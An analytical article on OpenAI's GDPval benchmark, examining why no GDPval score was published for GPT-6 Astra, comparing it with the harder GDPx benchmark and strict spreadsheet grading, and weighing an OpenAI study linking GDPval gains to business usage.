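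TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called the lack of a GDPval score "an odd omission" given that definition. It argued that the omission didn't invalidate Astra's other results but left "an analytical gap", because OpenAI's case for AGI relied on specialized tests. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) similarly concluded that the published results don't establish how well Astra performs across economically valuable work.

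These critics have a point, because OpenAI's definition requires a comparison with people, and the tables of work tests on the launch page compare Astra only with other AI models. The page does report a human comparison for ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract environments whose rules the player has to discover, but nobody is paid to do this. The result also depended heavily on the setup. EconoTimes reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a program that carried its reasoning over from one request to the next, and 62.7% with the test's standard program.

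Even a very high GDPval score wouldn't have shown that Astra met the definition of AGI, although the test has a human baseline and OpenAI had linked it to AGI in a 2025 interview with Axios. If winning more comparisons than it lost were enough, GPT-5.2 would have qualified in December 2025, nine months before Brockman's announcement. GDPval also leaves out physical work, and it can't show that a system is "highly autonomous", because a person has already defined each task. A low score would have been more informative. If experts had preferred human work to Astra's even on these well-defined tasks, it would have been hard to argue that the model outperforms people at most valuable work.

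### Why there may have been no score

OpenAI gave no reason on the Astra launch page for omitting a GDPval score, so any explanation is partly a guess. Cost is not a convincing explanation, because repeating the September 2025 design of 1,980 comparisons, at the paper's average of $86 per review, would have cost about $170,000, very little for a company training its largest model so far. Time doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either. OpenAI's staff had access to Astra weeks before the launch, and three graders per occupation could each finish their share of the comparisons in a few working days.

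Another possibility is that Astra did badly. It rated lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, apparently because its documents looked plainer. Human experts also care about presentation, so they might have ranked the two models the same way. This would explain why OpenAI dropped the GDPval-AA row it had included in July.

There is some evidence against this explanation. OpenAI published other unflattering results for Astra, including an overall score of 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. More importantly, OpenAI had already left out the experts' score in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had no obvious reason to hide that score, since the AI judges had found a large improvement. The omission for Astra was therefore at least the second in a row, though the critics treated it as new.

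The most likely reason for the change in July is that scores were already near the top of the scale. In April, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 175 Elo points based on the experts' scores and by 531 points in the GDPval-AA ratings, which use AI judges. Sol led GPT-5.5 by 254 points in the GDPval-AA ratings. If the experts' gap was again a third as large, Sol was about 85 points ahead and would have scored around 90%, up from 85% for GPT-5.5. This rough estimate relies on a single pair of models and treats ties as wins, so it could easily be several points off. A five-point gain might not have been distinguishable from chance, and it would have made a less impressive headline than a 254-point jump.

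Both explanations could be true. OpenAI may have stopped publishing the scores in July because they no longer showed much, and then had another reason not to resume with Astra.

OpenAI evidently kept using GDPval internally in some form. In December it published a study of business customers that compares GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval across 19 kinds of department, so OpenAI must have had results for at least GPT-5.6 and an earlier model. Newsroom America's summary of the study, *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), doesn't mention whether the graders were experts or AI models.

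### Had the test lost its use?

By late 2026 the strongest objection to GDPval was that it tested the wrong kind of assignment for the newest models. Kan and colleagues called it "woefully inadequate" for evaluating them and wrote that when OpenAI designed it, "agents weren't really even a thing yet". This is an exaggeration, because OpenAI had let its models search the web and run code from the start. But a GDPval task does consist of one request and one submission, while companies increasingly use models for longer projects that change along the way.

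On Astra's launch page, OpenAI emphasizes that the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that it can take on new requirements halfway through a task while keeping track of the old ones. These abilities are useful in an office, but GDPval cannot reward them. A model that stopped to ask a sensible question would lose to one that guessed, because it would have submitted nothing.

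As Mowshowitz had argued in the spring, GDPval had also become poor at ranking the best models. But it may still be useful for other purposes, such as testing whether AI does as well as people. That requires people in the comparison, and most of the newer work tests don't have them. Regular scores would also reveal setbacks. If experts had graded Astra and its score had fallen from 90% to 80%, customers would have learned that the model with the best results in mathematics was a worse choice for client documents.

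OpenAI could have made the existing grading more informative without writing new tasks. It could have reported clear wins, as it did in December 2025, because they leave more room for improvement than wins or ties. It could also have replaced the experts' deliverables with those of a strong model, as Patwardhan and colleagues suggested in the paper. That would solve the crowding near the top of the scale but lose the comparison with people. GDPval-AA has the same advantage and drawback, and it also uses AI judges.

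Kan and colleagues complained in November that GDPval and its derivatives were still the most widely reported general-purpose benchmark at major launches. One of their examples is the GPT-5.6 launch, where OpenAI reported a GDPval-AA rating. By then, OpenAI's launch tables still included results on GDPval's tasks, but professionals no longer graded the work.

### GDPx and its top score of 12%

SemiAnalysis's answer to these problems is GDPx, a benchmark it released with the article on November 2, 2026. According to the benchmark's website, *GDPx*, it has 206 tasks in 11 fields, and 14 partner companies helped build it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

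Kan and colleagues deliberately chose their fields differently from GDPval. They think it is a mistake to start from shares of GDP when testing the most advanced models, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where such models earn a high return. They therefore test chip design, cybersecurity, biology, quantitative trading and AI research, among others, and leave out government, real estate and insurance.

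A sector's share of GDP is a crude guide to where AI is useful. Real estate is the largest sector in GDPval, but its share of GDP includes the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves, which involves hardly any work. This has a limited effect on GDPval scores, though, because GDPval used GDP only to choose which sectors to include. Real estate and information each have 25 tasks in the published set, although information's share of GDP is less than half as large.

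Which approach is better depends on the question. An investor who wants to know which model will earn the most from chip designers doesn't need to know how well each one writes a concierge's manual. But a government that wants to know how AI could affect office workers would learn little from a test that leaves out government offices. The millions of people who process claims, leases and permits also won't be reassured that AI companies expect to make their first trillion dollars from other kinds of work.

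It is tempting to compare GDPx's 12% with GPT-5.5's 85% on GDPval and conclude that one of them must be wrong. Both can be right, because they measure different things:

| | GDPval | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Model released | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Choice of fields | Contribution to US GDP | Expected value of advanced AI |
| Difficulty | Typical of an experienced professional's work | Hard for the best models |
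| Success | Work at least as good as an expert's | Solving the task |

The row on difficulty is important for interpreting low scores. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time. If designers aim for tasks like that, a low score is a sign that they succeeded. It does not measure how much of a typical lawyer's or engineer's work a model can do.

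The row on success matters just as much. Suppose a task has ten requirements. A model that meets nine should beat an expert who meets eight, so it succeeds by GDPval's standard, but it fails a test that demands all ten. If every task went this way, the model would have a win rate of 100% and a pass rate of zero. GDPx ranks only AI models, so its scores don't show whether a human specialist would solve 90% of the same tasks or 20%.

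A spreadsheet test by the data company Surge AI shows how quickly strict grading lowers scores. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, gave models 70 workplace requests, each with a complete workbook or data file, and counted an attempt as a success only if it met every criterion in an expert's rubric. The best of 20 model configurations, with Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. The rubrics have 791 criteria in total, or about 11 per request. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a request with 11.3 criteria with probability

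p^11.3.

For a pass rate of 38.3%, p is about 0.92, so a model that gets 92% of the details right would fail more than 60% of the requests. This is only an illustration, because the real criteria are not independent, and one misread column can break several of them. Which figure is more relevant depends on the job, since a single wrong total can ruin a financial model, but a missing footnote in a background memo takes a minute to fix.

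GDPx has weaknesses of its own. Kan and colleagues report that nearly every model scored 0 on the finance and legal tasks, which makes those tasks useless for ranking models today. They also point out that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the overall result partly measures what a model is allowed to do. Several of the companies involved in such tests, including Surge AI, supply AI developers with specialist data, so they benefit when the results show that models still have a lot to learn. OpenAI, by contrast, had an interest in showing that its models performed well when it published GDPval scores.

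### Do GDPval gains predict business use?

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI published the study of business customers, by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar of its economic research group. The study covers users of ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise between April 20 and November 22, a period that includes the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Newsroom America reports that weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold. The large models' share of requests must have grown about 2.5-fold, so it was at most 40% in April.

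Technical departments such as engineering and IT used the large models more than departments such as administration and sales, but the differences don't seem dramatic. The average user in a research department sent these models a 1.18 times larger share of their messages than the average business user did.

For each of the 19 departments, the researchers then compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval in that kind of work with the proportional growth in the large models' share of usage. The correlation was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) states in a section heading that larger GDPval gains "are associated with" faster growth in usage.

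That is true of these 19 departments, but the evidence for a general link is weak. A correlation of 0.34 means GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With 19 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69. If GDPval gains were unrelated to usage growth, a correlation at least this far from zero would still appear about 15% of the time.

The true correlation could also be stronger than 0.34. The published part of GDPval has only five tasks per occupation. If the researchers used those tasks, each department's measured gain contains a lot of random error, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. GPT-5.5 was also already close to the top of the scale, which would have left little room for gains in the departments where it did best.

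A link wouldn't show that better GDPval performance caused the extra use. OpenAI may have improved the model and its product features for the same kinds of work at the same time, and a new spreadsheet tool could attract a finance department whatever the model's score. Proportional growth also favours departments that started low, because a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. The study measures requests, so it can't show whether the work got better or took less time, or whether customers simply accepted a new default model.

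Mokski and Sarkar concluded only that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but don't account for everything that influences it. GDPval could therefore be useful even if it can't rank the best models. The study also provides a kind of evidence that was missing in 2025, when nobody had connected the scores to what companies did with the models. But it covers only OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI profits when they move to its more expensive models.

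An estimate for software developers suggests that such links can weaken over time. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reported in October that a 10-point gain in model intelligence is now associated with 20% more developer traffic across the leading AI companies, compared with nearly 69% in late 2025. The estimate covers developers rather than the office workers in OpenAI's study, and its measure of intelligence isn't GDPval. The two findings are compatible, since better models can keep attracting more use even if each gain adds less than before.
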